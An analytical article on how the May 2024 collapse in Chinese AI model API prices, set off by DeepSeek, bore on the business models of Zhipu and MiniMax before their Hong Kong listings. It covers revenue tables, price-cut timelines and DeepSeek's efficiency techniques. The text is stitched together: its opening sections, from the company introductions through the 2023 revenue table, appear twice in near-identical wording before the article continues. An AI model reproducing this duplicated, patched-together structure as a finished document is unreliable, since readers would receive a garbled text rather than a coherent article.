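# How the 2024 fall in Chinese AI model prices affected Zhipu and MiniMax before their stock market listings

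## The two companies and how they sold their models before May 2024

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese companies that train large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Zhipu, which also uses the name Z.ai, grew out of a university laboratory in Beijing and sells mostly to businesses and public bodies. MiniMax is based in Shanghai, and most of its users are on its consumer apps. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, a day apart. In May 2024, their Chinese competitor DeepSeek began selling a capable model far below the going price, and within weeks most of the large Chinese providers cut their own prices.

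A common account holds that those cuts shaped the business models the two companies had when they listed. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) says that DeepSeek set off a 92% fall in average API prices between May 2024 and January 2025, "forcing both to pivot business models before IPO". An API is a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model that the provider runs. In this account, Zhipu relied more on installing models inside its customers' own systems, where a cheap standard API could not easily compete. MiniMax focused on apps, whose users pay for a conversation or a video rather than by the token, the unit of text by which providers bill.

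The price collapse of May 2024 can explain only changes in a company's business that began or sped up after that month. Even those changes could have another cause, since 2024 also brought new models and new products. The China Innovation Watch article itself gives reason for caution about the causal claim, because it dates MiniMax's first role-play app to October 2022 and attributes the company's turn to foreign markets to regulators.

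### Ways to sell a language model

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and each request costs the operator money because it occupies expensive chips. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a product, which includes inference. MiniMax books training under research and development, so training does not reduce its gross margin. Inference made up 95% of MiniMax's cost of sales in 2023. The effect of a price cut on a seller's gross margin therefore depends largely on who pays for inference.

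API customers pay per token and the provider pays for the chips, so the effect of a price cut on the provider's margin depends on what happens to its costs. Suppose a provider charges RMB10 ($1.40) per million tokens, ignoring the usual difference between input and output prices, and spends RMB6 on inference. It keeps RMB4, a gross margin of 40%. If a rival forces it to cut its price to RMB5 ($0.70), it loses RMB1 on every million tokens, a margin of minus 20%, and each new customer adds to the loss. If its engineers then halve the cost of inference to RMB3, the margin returns to 40%, but the provider keeps only RMB2 per million tokens and must sell twice as many to earn the gross profit it had before.

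In an on-premise deployment, the customer buys a licence, installation and support, and runs the model on its own computers. China Innovation Watch attributes the high margins on these contracts to the customer supplying the infrastructure, which leaves the seller with no continuing inference cost. If the same provider sells a licence for RMB1 million and spends RMB400,000 on engineers, its margin is 60% both before and after the API price cut. The cut puts pressure on licence prices indirectly, when a customer who could use either option compares the licence with the cheaper API and asks for a discount.

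Many of Zhipu's customers have less freedom to choose. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a reading of both companies' listing documents, notes that public-sector clients prefer on-premise deployment for privacy reasons. The API price hardly matters to a bank or ministry that will not send its data to an outside cloud. Zhipu books on-premise revenue when the customer accepts the finished installation, so a few large deliveries can swing a half-year's figures, whereas API revenue builds up as customers use the model.

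Consumer apps make money in several ways, and the company pays for inference in all of them. Some users pay a monthly fee for extra features, while others buy credits or virtual items inside the app. Zhang and Lu describe in *China's AI Boyfriends* how users of Xingye, MiniMax's companion app for the Chinese market, spend in-game currency on random draws of cards that show different sides of a character. Advertising brings in revenue even from users who pay nothing, since the advertiser pays when someone views or clicks an ad.

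A rival's cheaper API does not directly reduce this income. If a subscriber pays RMB30 a month and uses 3 million tokens, the provider in the example spends RMB18 on inference and keeps 40%. If the cost of inference halved, the provider would keep 70%, because nothing forces it to pass the saving on. The risk comes from the many users who chat for hours and never pay. Cheap APIs may also do some harm in the longer run by making it cheaper for others to build a competing app.

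### Zhipu

Zhipu came out of the Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing met there and founded the company in June 2019. Tang's main project at the time was AMiner, a search platform for academic work. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, Zhipu committed to large models and took part in Wudao 2.0, a Chinese project that produced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, the values a model learns during training. It then began developing its own smaller models, called GLM.

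In 2021 Zhipu released the GLM framework and opened the platform through which it still sells its models. In 2022 it published the weights of GLM-130B, its first model on the scale of 100 billion parameters, for anyone to download. By then, well before Chinese companies began competing on token prices, Zhipu was earning money from both on-premise deployment and what it calls cloud-based deployment, in which it hosts the models and customers use them over the internet.

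### MiniMax, Glow and Talkie

MiniMax incorporated its parent company in the Cayman Islands in June 2021, set up its Shanghai and Beijing units that November, and began operating in January 2022. Its founder, Yan Junjie, had been a vice president at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. MiniMax's first text model, abab 1, followed in April 2022 for use in the company's own products.

Glow, an app for creating and talking to AI characters, was the first of those products to reach the public. It appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Zhang and Lu say it had close to five million users within four months. MiniMax does not name Glow in its account of its history, but mentions an "experimental intelligent dialogue product" from the same month, with about 100,000 users by the end of 2022. If this is Glow, as the date and description suggest, either nearly all the growth came in the first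 weeks of 2023 or the two counts measure different things.

Glow disappeared from Chinese app stores in March 2023. KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom*, a translation of reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, says that nobody gave an official reason. MiniMax staff and industry insiders blamed loosely moderated chats, which is plausible. One unnamed product manager estimated that 80% of users had created borderline or explicit sexual content with their characters. Glow did not vanish altogether, however. In February 2024, NDTV carried an AFP report in which a woman in Xi'an described the Glow character she regarded as her boyfriend. The report cited Chinese trade publications as saying that the app was downloaded thousands of times a day.

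China had no dedicated rules for generative AI when Glow left the app stores. Regulators published draft measures in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a law firm's note by Xie and Zhao (2023). The measures require any service able to shape public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. TMTPost lists Zhipu's GLM and MiniMax's abab among the first models to clear registration, announced on 31 August 2023.

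MiniMax replaced Glow with two apps. Talkie, for users outside China, came out in June 2023. Xingye, for users in China, followed on 9 September, shortly after the company's model cleared registration. A product manager told 36Kr, in the KrASIA translation, that Xingye needed a strict filter for sensitive language to meet licensing requirements, and that a frustrated user who swore at a character would be told to stay positive. Xingye fell short of MiniMax's expectations, while Talkie found an audience in countries with looser rules.

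Regulation may not be the only reason MiniMax went abroad. It had incorporated the Singapore subsidiary that now operates its apps in September 2022, a month before Glow launched and six months before Glow ran into trouble. Yan also gave a commercial motive. The Star's *Chinese AI social media apps see demand rise in overseas markets* (2024) quotes Yan as saying in May 2024 that there was "more free competition in many foreign markets", because large technology companies dominated the mainland. The remark is weak evidence for the common account, even though it dates from the month of DeepSeek's price cut. Yan was talking about the power of the big companies, and Talkie had by then been on sale abroad for eleven months.

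### Revenue before the price cuts

The last full year before the cuts was 2023. Zhipu reports in yuan and MiniMax in dollars.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Zhipu: revenue** | RMB57.4 million | RMB124.5 million |
| On-premise deployment, share of revenue | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| Cloud-based deployment, share of revenue | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| On-premise gross margin | 53.6% | 68.2% |
| Cloud-based gross margin | 76.1% | 31.0% |
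| **MiniMax: revenue** | none | $3.46 million |
| Open Platform and enterprise services, share of revenue | – | 78.1% |
| Apps, share of revenue | – | 21.9% |
| Mainland China, share of revenue | – | 80.8% |
| Open Platform and enterprise gross margin | – | 75.1% |
| Apps gross margin | – | −380.2% |

On these figures, Zhipu had little room to pivot to on-premise work because it already relied on it. If anything, it was moving slightly away from it in 2023, when cloud revenue more than quadrupled, from RMB2.6 million to RMB11.9 million, while on-premise revenue roughly doubled. The price collapse could have pushed Zhipu towards on-premise contracts only if this shift slowed or reversed after May 2024.

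Zhipu's cloud margin fell from 76.1% in 2022 to 31.0% in 2023, before DeepSeek cut its prices. The 2022 figure rests on very little revenue, so its height may not mean much. But any later pressure on that margin started from 31%, which is lower than the margins often associated with software.

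## The two companies and how they sold their models before May 2024

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese companies that train large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of a university laboratory in Beijing and sells mostly to businesses and public bodies. MiniMax is based in Shanghai, and most of its users are on consumer apps. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, a day apart. In May 2024, a Chinese competitor named DeepSeek had begun selling a capable model far below the going price, and within weeks most of the large Chinese providers cut their own prices.

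A common account holds that the 2024 price cuts gave Zhipu and MiniMax the business models they had when they listed. *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (China Innovation Watch, 2026) states this most plainly, saying that DeepSeek set off a 92% fall in the price of API access, "forcing both to pivot business models before IPO". An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model that the provider runs, and the 92% figure compares average prices in May 2024 and January 2025. On this account, Zhipu relied more on installing models inside customers' own systems, where a cheap standard API could not easily compete. MiniMax focused on apps, whose users pay for a conversation or a video rather than per token, the unit of text by which providers bill.

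This is a claim about cause, so the order of events matters. The price collapse of May 2024 can explain only changes that began or sped up after that month. Even those changes could have another cause, since 2024 also brought new models and products. The article itself gives a reason for caution, because China Innovation Watch dates MiniMax's first role-play app to October 2022, well before the collapse, and attributes the company's turn to foreign markets to regulators.

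### Ways to sell a language model

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and each request costs the operator money because it occupies expensive chips. Inference costs reduce gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a product. MiniMax books training under research and development, so training does not reduce its gross margin. Inference made up 95% of MiniMax's cost of sales in 2023. The effect of a price cut on a seller's margin therefore depends largely on who pays for inference.

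With an API, the customer pays per token and the provider pays for the chips, so the effect of a price cut on margins depends on what happens to the provider's costs. Suppose a provider charges RMB10 ($1.40) per million tokens, ignoring the usual difference between input and output prices, and spends RMB6 on inference. It keeps RMB4, a gross margin of 40%. If a rival forces its price down to RMB5 ($0.70), it loses RMB1 on every million tokens, a margin of minus 20%, and each new customer adds to the loss. If its engineers then halve the cost of inference to RMB3, the margin returns to 40%, but revenue per token is half what it was, so the provider must sell twice as many tokens to earn the same gross profit as before.

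With on-premise deployment, the customer buys a licence, along with installation and support, and runs the model on its own computers. According to China Innovation Watch, such contracts keep high margins because the customer supplies the infrastructure, so the seller bears no continuing inference cost. If a provider sells a licence for RMB1 million and spends RMB400,000 on engineers, its margin is 60% both before and after an API price cut. The cut puts pressure on licence prices indirectly, when a customer who could use either option compares the licence with the cheaper API and asks for a discount.

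Many of Zhipu's customers have less freedom to choose. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which examines both companies' listing documents, reports that public-sector clients prefer on-premise deployment for privacy reasons. The API price hardly matters to a bank or ministry that will not send its data to an outside cloud. Zhipu books on-premise revenue when the customer accepts the finished installation, so a few large deliveries can swing a half-year's figures and make trends harder to follow. API revenue builds up as customers use the model.

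Consumer apps make money in several ways, and in all of them the company pays for inference. Subscribers pay a monthly fee for extra features, and other users buy credits or virtual items. *China's AI Boyfriends*, by Zhang and Lu, describes how users of Xingye, MiniMax's companion app for the Chinese market, spend in-game currency on random draws of cards that show different sides of a character. Advertisers pay when someone views or clicks an ad, so even users who pay nothing bring in revenue.

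A rival's cheaper API does not directly reduce this income. For example, if a subscriber pays RMB30 a month and uses 3 million tokens, and the provider spends RMB18 on inference, it keeps 40% of the fee. If the cost of inference halved, the provider would keep 70%, because nothing forces it to pass the saving on. The risk comes from the many users who chat for hours and never pay. In the longer run, cheap APIs may also do some harm by making it cheaper to build a competing app.

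### Zhipu

Zhipu came out of the Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University. According to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing met there and founded the company in June 2019. Until then, Tang had worked mainly on AMiner, a search platform for academic research. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, Zhipu committed itself to large models and took part in Wudao 2.0, a Chinese project that produced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It then turned to smaller models of its own, under the name GLM.

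In 2021 Zhipu released the GLM framework and opened the platform through which it still sells its models. In 2022 it published the weights of GLM-130B, its first model on the scale of 100 billion parameters, for anyone to download. By then it was earning money from on-premise deployment and from what it calls cloud-based deployment, in which Zhipu hosts the models and customers use them over the internet.

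### MiniMax, Glow and Talkie

MiniMax incorporated its parent company in the Cayman Islands in June 2021, set up its Shanghai and Beijing units that November, and began operating in January 2022, so its founding can be dated to either year. Its founder, Yan Junjie, had been a vice president at SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company. MiniMax's first text model, abab 1, followed in April 2022 for use in the company's own products.

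The first of those products to reach the public was Glow, an app for creating and talking to AI characters, released in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Zhang and Lu report that it had close to five million users within four months. MiniMax's account of its history does not name Glow, but it mentions an "experimental intelligent dialogue product" from the same month, with about 100,000 users by the end of 2022. The date and description suggest that this was Glow. If so, either nearly all the growth came in the first weeks of 2023 or the two counts measure different things.

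Glow disappeared from Chinese app stores in March 2023. Nobody gave an official reason, according to KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom*, a translation of reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. MiniMax staff and industry insiders blamed loosely moderated chats, and one product manager said that 80% of users had created borderline or explicit adult content with their characters. The figure comes from a single unnamed employee, but the explanation is plausible. Glow did not vanish altogether. In February 2024, NDTV carried an AFP report in which a woman from Xi'an described her romance with a Glow character. The report also cited Chinese trade publications as saying that the app was downloaded thousands of times a day.

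Glow left the stores before China had rules for generative AI services. The internet regulator published a draft in April 2023, and the final measures took effect on 15 August, according to Xie and Zhao (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a law firm's note on the filing and assessment duties. Under the measures, the provider of a service able to shape public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. TMTPost lists Zhipu's GLM and MiniMax's abab in the first batch of models to clear registration, on 31 August 2023.

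MiniMax replaced Glow with two apps. It released Talkie, for users outside China, in June 2023 and Xingye, for users in China, on 9 September, shortly after the company's model had cleared registration. Compliance made Xingye duller. A product manager told 36Kr, as translated by KrASIA, that the app needed a strict filter for sensitive language to meet licensing requirements, and a frustrated user who swore at a character would be told to stay positive. Xingye fell short of MiniMax's expectations, while Talkie attracted users in countries with looser rules.

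Regulation may not be the only reason MiniMax went abroad. In September 2022, a month before Glow launched and six months before it ran into trouble, MiniMax incorporated the Singapore subsidiary that now operates its apps. Yan also gave a commercial motive. The Star's *Chinese AI social media apps see demand rise in overseas markets* (2024) quotes a May 2024 remark in which Yan saw "more free competition in many foreign markets" because large technology companies dominated the mainland. Yan made the remark in the month of DeepSeek's price cut, but it is weak evidence for the common account because Yan was complaining about the power of the big companies, and Talkie had by then been available abroad for about eleven months.

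### Revenue before the price cuts

The last full year before the cuts was 2023. Zhipu reports in yuan and MiniMax in dollars.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu: total revenue | RMB57.4 million | RMB124.5 million |
| On-premise deployment, share of revenue | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| Cloud-based deployment, share of revenue | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| On-premise gross margin | 53.6% | 68.2% |
| Cloud-based gross margin | 76.1% | 31.0% |
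| MiniMax: total revenue | none | $3.46 million |
| Open Platform and enterprise services, share of revenue | – | 78.1% |
| AI-native products (its own apps), share of revenue | – | 21.9% |
| Mainland China, share of revenue | – | 80.8% |
| Open Platform and enterprise gross margin | – | 75.1% |
| AI-native products gross margin | – | −380.2% |

These figures show that Zhipu already did mostly on-premise work before the price collapse, so it had little room to pivot towards it. If anything, the company was slowly shifting towards cloud sales. Its cloud revenue more than quadrupled in 2023, from RMB2.6 million to RMB11.9 million, while on-premise revenue roughly doubled. The price collapse could have pushed Zhipu towards on-premise contracts only if that shift slowed or reversed after May 2024.

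Zhipu's cloud margin fell from 76.1% in 2022 to 31.0% in 2023, before DeepSeek cut its prices. The exact 2022 level means little because it rests on very little revenue, but any later fall in the cloud margin started from 31%. On-premise contracts also had some computing costs. Zhipu paid RMB12.0 million in 2023 for the computing power behind its services, while the cloud segment cost RMB8.2 million in total, so at least RMB3.8 million must have gone into on-premise work. That minimum is about a tenth of what the on-premise contracts cost to deliver, small enough that the usual explanation for their high margins broadly holds.

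MiniMax seems to fit the common account better. In 2023 it earned more than three-quarters of its revenue from its Open Platform (the API business) and related enterprise services. These sales had a high margin and were mostly in mainland China, so a domestic price war could hurt the company. But the business was new and depended on a few customers. MiniMax signed its first API customer in May 2023, seven months after Glow appeared. Only about 100 customers spent $50 or more on the API that year, and the company's five largest customers brought in 60.5% of all revenue. The largest paid $1.3 million, close to half of what the Open Platform and enterprise services earned. Those earnings also included licences and dedicated computing capacity, so not all of them depended on token prices.

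MiniMax spent heavily on promoting its apps, even though they were not its main source of revenue. In 2023 it spent $22.0 million on promotion, a category that covers marketing and user-growth campaigns for the apps. That was twenty-nine times the $758,000 the apps earned, which suggests that MiniMax did not see its future in API sales.

The mainland share of 80.8% is misleading in a similar way, because it mostly reflects the API and enterprise customers. Revenue from outside mainland China was about $663,000, mostly from the United States. The Open Platform sold very little abroad at this stage (only $0.1 million even in the first nine months of 2024), so most of this revenue probably came from Talkie. MiniMax's small consumer business already earned most of its revenue overseas.

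The apps earned little. Talkie and Xingye averaged 2.9 million monthly users in 2023, but only 119,700 people paid anything during the year, about $6 each, and MiniMax did not yet earn advertising revenue. Every dollar of app revenue cost $4.80 to deliver. MiniMax built its audience before prices collapsed, passing 10 million monthly users in April 2024, the month before DeepSeek's price cut. The collapse could still have pushed MiniMax to make money from that audience sooner.

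## How far API prices fell, May 2024 to January 2025

In the spring of 2024, a Chinese provider's flagship, or most capable model, usually cost RMB100 ($14) or more per million tokens. Baidu and Alibaba each charged RMB120 ($17), for ERNIE 4.0 and Qwen-Max, and Zhipu charged RMB100 for GLM-4, with the same rate for input and output. Light models, which are smaller and cheaper to run, mostly cost between RMB5 and RMB15 ($0.70 to $2.10). That May, providers cut the prices of their cheaper models first, and they left most flagship prices unchanged for months.

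### The cuts of May 2024

DeepSeek, backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released the DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 May. It charged RMB1 ($0.14) per million input tokens and RMB2 ($0.28) per million output tokens. V2 ranked among the top Chinese models on performance and price, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, another translation from 36Kr. DeepSeek was therefore charging less for a near-flagship model than most rivals charged for a light one.

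Zhipu reacted within five days, cutting GLM-3-Turbo, its entry-level model, from RMB5 to RMB1 on 11 May. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, followed on 15 May, pricing Doubao Pro at RMB0.8 ($0.11) per million input tokens and RMB2 per million output tokens. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) reports that ByteDance called this 99% below the industry average for business users. The comparison was flattering, because the more exact figure in circulation, 99.3%, is the gap between RMB0.8 and the RMB120 that Baidu and Alibaba charged for their flagship models. Doubao Pro was 90% cheaper than Alibaba's light model, Qwen-Turbo, which cost RMB8.

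On 21 May Alibaba cut the prices of nine Qwen models by up to 97%, according to Le in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*. The largest cut was to Qwen-Long, a general-purpose model for long documents, whose input price fell from RMB20 ($2.80) to RMB0.5 ($0.07) per million tokens. Four hours later Baidu made two light models, ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite, free. The next day iFlytek, which makes the Spark chatbot, announced an input price equivalent to RMB21 ($2.90) per million tokens. If that applied to Spark V3.5, which had cost RMB240 a few days earlier, it was a cut of about 91%. Tencent lowered its prices too.

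The well-known start-up 01.AI did not join the price cuts. Its chief executive, Lee Kai-Fu, said on 21 May that the company would keep charging RMB20 for its newest model, Yi-Large. None of the accounts by KrASIA, Lim and Le lists MiniMax among the companies that cut prices.

The cuts also did not apply to every model or service. *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析* (Wang and Wang, 2024), an analysis from the state-linked think tank CCID, found that the free models were mainly light ones and that high-performance and specialised models kept their prices. Providers lowered prices for tokens, subscriptions and API calls, but not for fine-tuning, training or deploying a model. This matters for Zhipu because deployment was the larger part of its business.

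### Why DeepSeek could charge so little

DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into smaller blocks, called experts, and routes each token to only a few of them. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) describes two refinements in DeepSeek's version. DeepSeek uses many small experts instead of a few large ones, which allows more combinations, and reserves some experts for knowledge that every token needs.

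V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them, about 9%, for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own later account of its designs, reports that training V2 took 155 billion arithmetic operations per token. It gives 394 billion for Qwen-72B, a dense model with less than a third as many parameters, and 2,448 billion for the dense LLaMA-405B. Answering a request takes less arithmetic than training on the same text, so these numbers overstate the work of serving a customer, but the ratio between them is still a reasonable guide. DeepSeek needed roughly 40% of the arithmetic for each token it sold that a 72-billion-parameter dense model would have needed.

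The saving depends on heavy traffic, because all 236 billion parameters must remain in memory in case the next token goes to any of the experts. A provider with few customers would pay for a lot of memory and leave most of it idle. When traffic is heavy, many requests share the same chips, so a low price that attracts customers also reduces the cost of serving each token.

The other large saving concerns memory. As a model writes a reply, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in the conversation. This store, the KV cache, grows with the conversation, and the chip must reread it for each new token. Zhao and colleagues explain that reading memory, not arithmetic, then becomes the main limit on speed.

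In the standard design, each layer of the model has several attention heads, which compare tokens in different ways, and every head keeps its own keys and values. For a model with *l* layers, *n* heads per layer and *d* numbers per head, the store for one token is

2 × *n* × *d* × *l*.

V2 compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one shared list, and keeps a small extra list that records word positions. Wang and Kantarcioglu give the total as

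4.5 × *d* × *l*,

which no longer depends on the number of heads. In a model with 64 heads, for example, the standard store would be 128 × *d* × *l*, so compression would remove 96% of it. DeepSeek reported that its method even outperformed standard attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising, because compression discards information, and suspect that the separate treatment of word positions accounts for the gain. DeepSeek had not published an experiment that would test this.

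Many rivals already saved memory with a simpler method, in which groups of attention heads share keys and values, so the commercial advantage was smaller than 96%. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same compression as V2, stores about 70 kilobytes per token, against 328 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for LLaMA-3.1 405B. A 32,000-token conversation therefore takes up about 2.2 gigabytes on V3 and 10.5 on the Qwen model. The same cache memory can hold between four and five times as many long conversations on V3, so the provider can spread the cost of each chip over more paying requests.

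These savings make DeepSeek's account of its pricing believable. In a July 2024 interview, translated by MR Online, its founder Liang Wenfeng said the rule was "neither to sell at a loss nor to seek excessive profits", and that the price left a modest margin. KrASIA estimates a higher gross margin, above 70%, on servers that High-Flyer already owned. That estimate assumes peak use, which a new service can rarely sustain, so Liang's description is probably more accurate. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces another translation of the interview, also attributes the price war to the new design's lower inference costs.

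### Cloud companies and start-ups

Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had a different reason to keep prices low. They run cloud businesses, and a cheap model can attract customers who then rent servers, storage and software tools. Wang and Wang note that customers on Baidu's Qianfan platform could call some models for free but paid by use for deployment, tuning, evaluation, data management and plug-ins.

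Baidu also had little revenue to lose from cutting prices. According to Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024), its cloud revenue in the first quarter of 2024 was RMB4.7 billion, of which only 6.9% came from AI models and other generative AI services. That is about RMB324 million ($45 million). Cheap models were a fairly inexpensive way to compete in the Chinese corporate cloud market, where growth had slowed from 15.9% in the first half of 2023 to 9.5% in the second and state telecom companies were taking market share.

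It is less clear whether the cloud companies sold below cost, because their own costs were also falling. Baidu said its inference costs had fallen to 1% of their original level, and ByteDance's cloud unit was also using mixture-of-experts designs. These are the companies' own claims, but they fit what DeepSeek had just demonstrated. It is safer to conclude only that the cloud companies could afford to lose money on tokens.

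Zhipu and MiniMax had no cloud business of that kind to make up for low profits on tokens. Wang and Wang thought start-ups would suffer either way, because they might run short of cash for research if they matched the cuts and might lose their users if they refused. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was more confident, telling TMTPost that the company could join the price war "without losing money" (Dong, 2024, *Zhipu AI announces second price cut in a month*). Zhipu's cloud segment did avoid a gross loss for 2024 as a whole, but its gross margin was only 3.4%.

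### What happened to the flagships

GLM-4's price is harder to trace than GLM-3-Turbo's. Zhipu still charged RMB100 per million tokens for GLM-4 on 17 May, and Wang and Wang recorded the same price after the other companies' cuts. On 5 June Zhipu announced a second round of price cuts. Dong says the company cut the price of its "most popular model" by more than half, but gives GLM-4's new price as RMB0.10 per 1,000 tokens, which equals the RMB100 per million it charged in May. Either the cut applied to another model or the reported price is wrong, so the announcement is poor evidence that GLM-4 became cheaper in June.

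By late August, Zhipu had a cheaper flagship model, *glm-4-plus*. The reseller 302.AI dates it to 29 August 2024 and charges $7 (about RMB50) per million tokens. This only approximates Zhipu's own price, because resellers add margins and convert currencies differently. Another reseller, OhMyGPT, has an undated listing for the same model at RMB5.5 ($0.77). The Zhipu prices listed near it are all multiples of 1.1, which suggests a 10% mark-up on an official price of RMB5. Zhipu's flagship price therefore probably fell 95% from its May 2024 level at some point. But the second and proportionally much larger cut, from about RMB50 to RMB5, could have come after January 2025.

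MiniMax also lowered prices by replacing its models, and it may have begun before DeepSeek did. In *The General Large Language Model abab6.5 Series* (2024), published on 17 April, MiniMax promised "significant cost advantages" for two new models, abab6.5 and the more efficient abab6.5s. A month later, abab6.5 cost RMB30 ($4.20) per million tokens and abab6.5s cost RMB10 ($1.40), while the older abab6 still cost RMB100. If RMB30 was the launch price, MiniMax had cut its flagship's price by 70% nearly three weeks before DeepSeek's V2 appeared.

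MiniMax released its next flagship, MiniMax-Text-01, on 15 January 2025. It lists the model at $0.20 (RMB1.4) for input, 95% less than abab6.5, and $1.10 (RMB7.9) for output, 74% less. 302.AI now sells the efficient model, *abab6.5s-chat*, for about RMB1, a tenth of its May 2024 price, but the date of that cut is unknown.

The price war later spread to models that interpret images. Alibaba cut prices a second time in September and a third time on 31 December, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants continue to slash prices of LLMs* (2025). In December it cut the input price of Qwen-VL-Max by 85%, to RMB3 ($0.42) per million tokens, and the price of Qwen-VL-Plus by 81%, to RMB1.5 ($0.21). Earlier that month, ByteDance had introduced a new Doubao model at RMB3.

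DeepSeek, by contrast, set a higher price for V3, which it released on 26 December. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI prices, lists V3 at $0.48 (RMB3.4) per million tokens. This price combines input and output tokens, apparently in a ratio of three to one, judging by Epoch AI's figures for other models. On that weighting V2 had cost RMB1.25 ($0.18), so V3 was 2.7 times as expensive. As a promotion, DeepSeek kept V3 at V2's rates of RMB1 for input and RMB2 for output until 8 February 2025. The company, which had started the price war, was therefore still charging its May 2024 rates for its main model when its reasoning model, R1, became famous in January.

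### The 92% figure

The commonly cited average price fall of 92% comes from China Innovation Watch, which attributes it to "pricing data" without naming the source, the models or the method. The figure doesn't appear to be in any public dataset. Some other details in the article are also unreliable. It says ByteDance cut prices after Alibaba, but ByteDance did so six days earlier. It also gives Alibaba's starting price as $1.10 (about RMB8), which was the price of Qwen-Turbo. The model that fell to $0.07 was Qwen-Long, which had cost RMB20.

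The table lists the changes that have both an earlier and a later price. It leaves out Doubao Pro and DeepSeek-V2, which were new products, and the two cuts without a date.

| Model | Date | Price before, per million tokens | Price after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo (light) | 11 May 2024 | RMB5 ($0.70) | RMB1 ($0.14) | 80% |
| Alibaba Qwen-Long, input | 21 May 2024 | RMB20 ($2.80) | RMB0.5 ($0.07) | 97.5% |
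| Baidu ERNIE Speed (light) | 21 May 2024 | paid | free | 100% |
| Baidu ERNIE Lite (light) | 21 May 2024 | paid | free | 100% |
| 01.AI Yi-Large (flagship) | 21 May 2024 | RMB20 ($2.80) | RMB20 ($2.80) | 0% |
| Zhipu GLM-4, then GLM-4-Plus (flagship) | 29 August 2024 | RMB100 ($14) | about RMB50 ($7) | 50% |
| Alibaba Qwen-VL-Plus, input (images) | 31 December 2024 | about RMB8 ($1.10) | RMB1.5 ($0.21) | 81% |
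| Alibaba Qwen-VL-Max, input (images) | 31 December 2024 | about RMB20 ($2.80) | RMB3 ($0.42) | 85% |
| MiniMax abab6.5, then MiniMax-Text-01 (flagship), input | 15 January 2025 | RMB30 ($4.20) | RMB1.4 ($0.20) | 95% |
| The same, output | 15 January 2025 | RMB30 ($4.20) | RMB7.9 ($1.10) | 74% |

The average fall can be close to 92% or well below it, depending on which prices are included and how they are averaged. The six cuts that Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu announced for models already on sale average 91%. Including the input prices of the three flagship rows lowers the average to about 77%. Averaging the prices themselves, instead of the percentages, gives more weight to expensive models. For example, the average price of GLM-3-Turbo and Zhipu's flagship fell 51%, from RMB52.5 in early May to about RMB25.5 at the end of August.

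The figure may come from a simpler claim by the research firm Gartner, which wrote by August 2024 that several Chinese providers had reduced the cost of API inference by more than 90%. That claim describes selected models at selected companies. Someone may later have turned it into an average for the whole market, but this is a guess.

The 92% fall could also be ordinary by worldwide standards. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a given level of performance fell worldwide by finding the cheapest model that reached a fixed score on a test. The price fell between nine-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year, which is equivalent to a 91% fall over eight months. If the 92% compares models of equal quality, Chinese prices fell about as fast as prices elsewhere, and DeepSeek's part in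 the fall is harder to isolate.

Statistical work on list prices gives better evidence of when prices fell than of how far they fell. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and searched for the date when their trend changed most. The paper used a Chow test, which checks whether separate trend lines before and after a date fit the data better than a single line. The strongest break was at 1 May 2024, with a reported probability of 0.5% that so large a difference would arise by chance. That figure is too low, because the test assumes a date fixed in advance and Du searched for the best one. Only nine of the prices are Chinese, five from DeepSeek and four from Alibaba. OpenAI also released the much cheaper GPT-4o that month, so the break cannot be attributed to DeepSeek alone.

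Du also finds that prices of models below $0.50 per million input tokens halved about every 1.1 years, while prices of models above $5 did not fall steadily, partly because providers charged a premium for new reasoning models. Even at the cheaper models' rate, prices would fall only about a third in eight months. The Chinese cuts to cheap models were far steeper than this long-run trend, although the prices are scattered and the trend fits them loosely.

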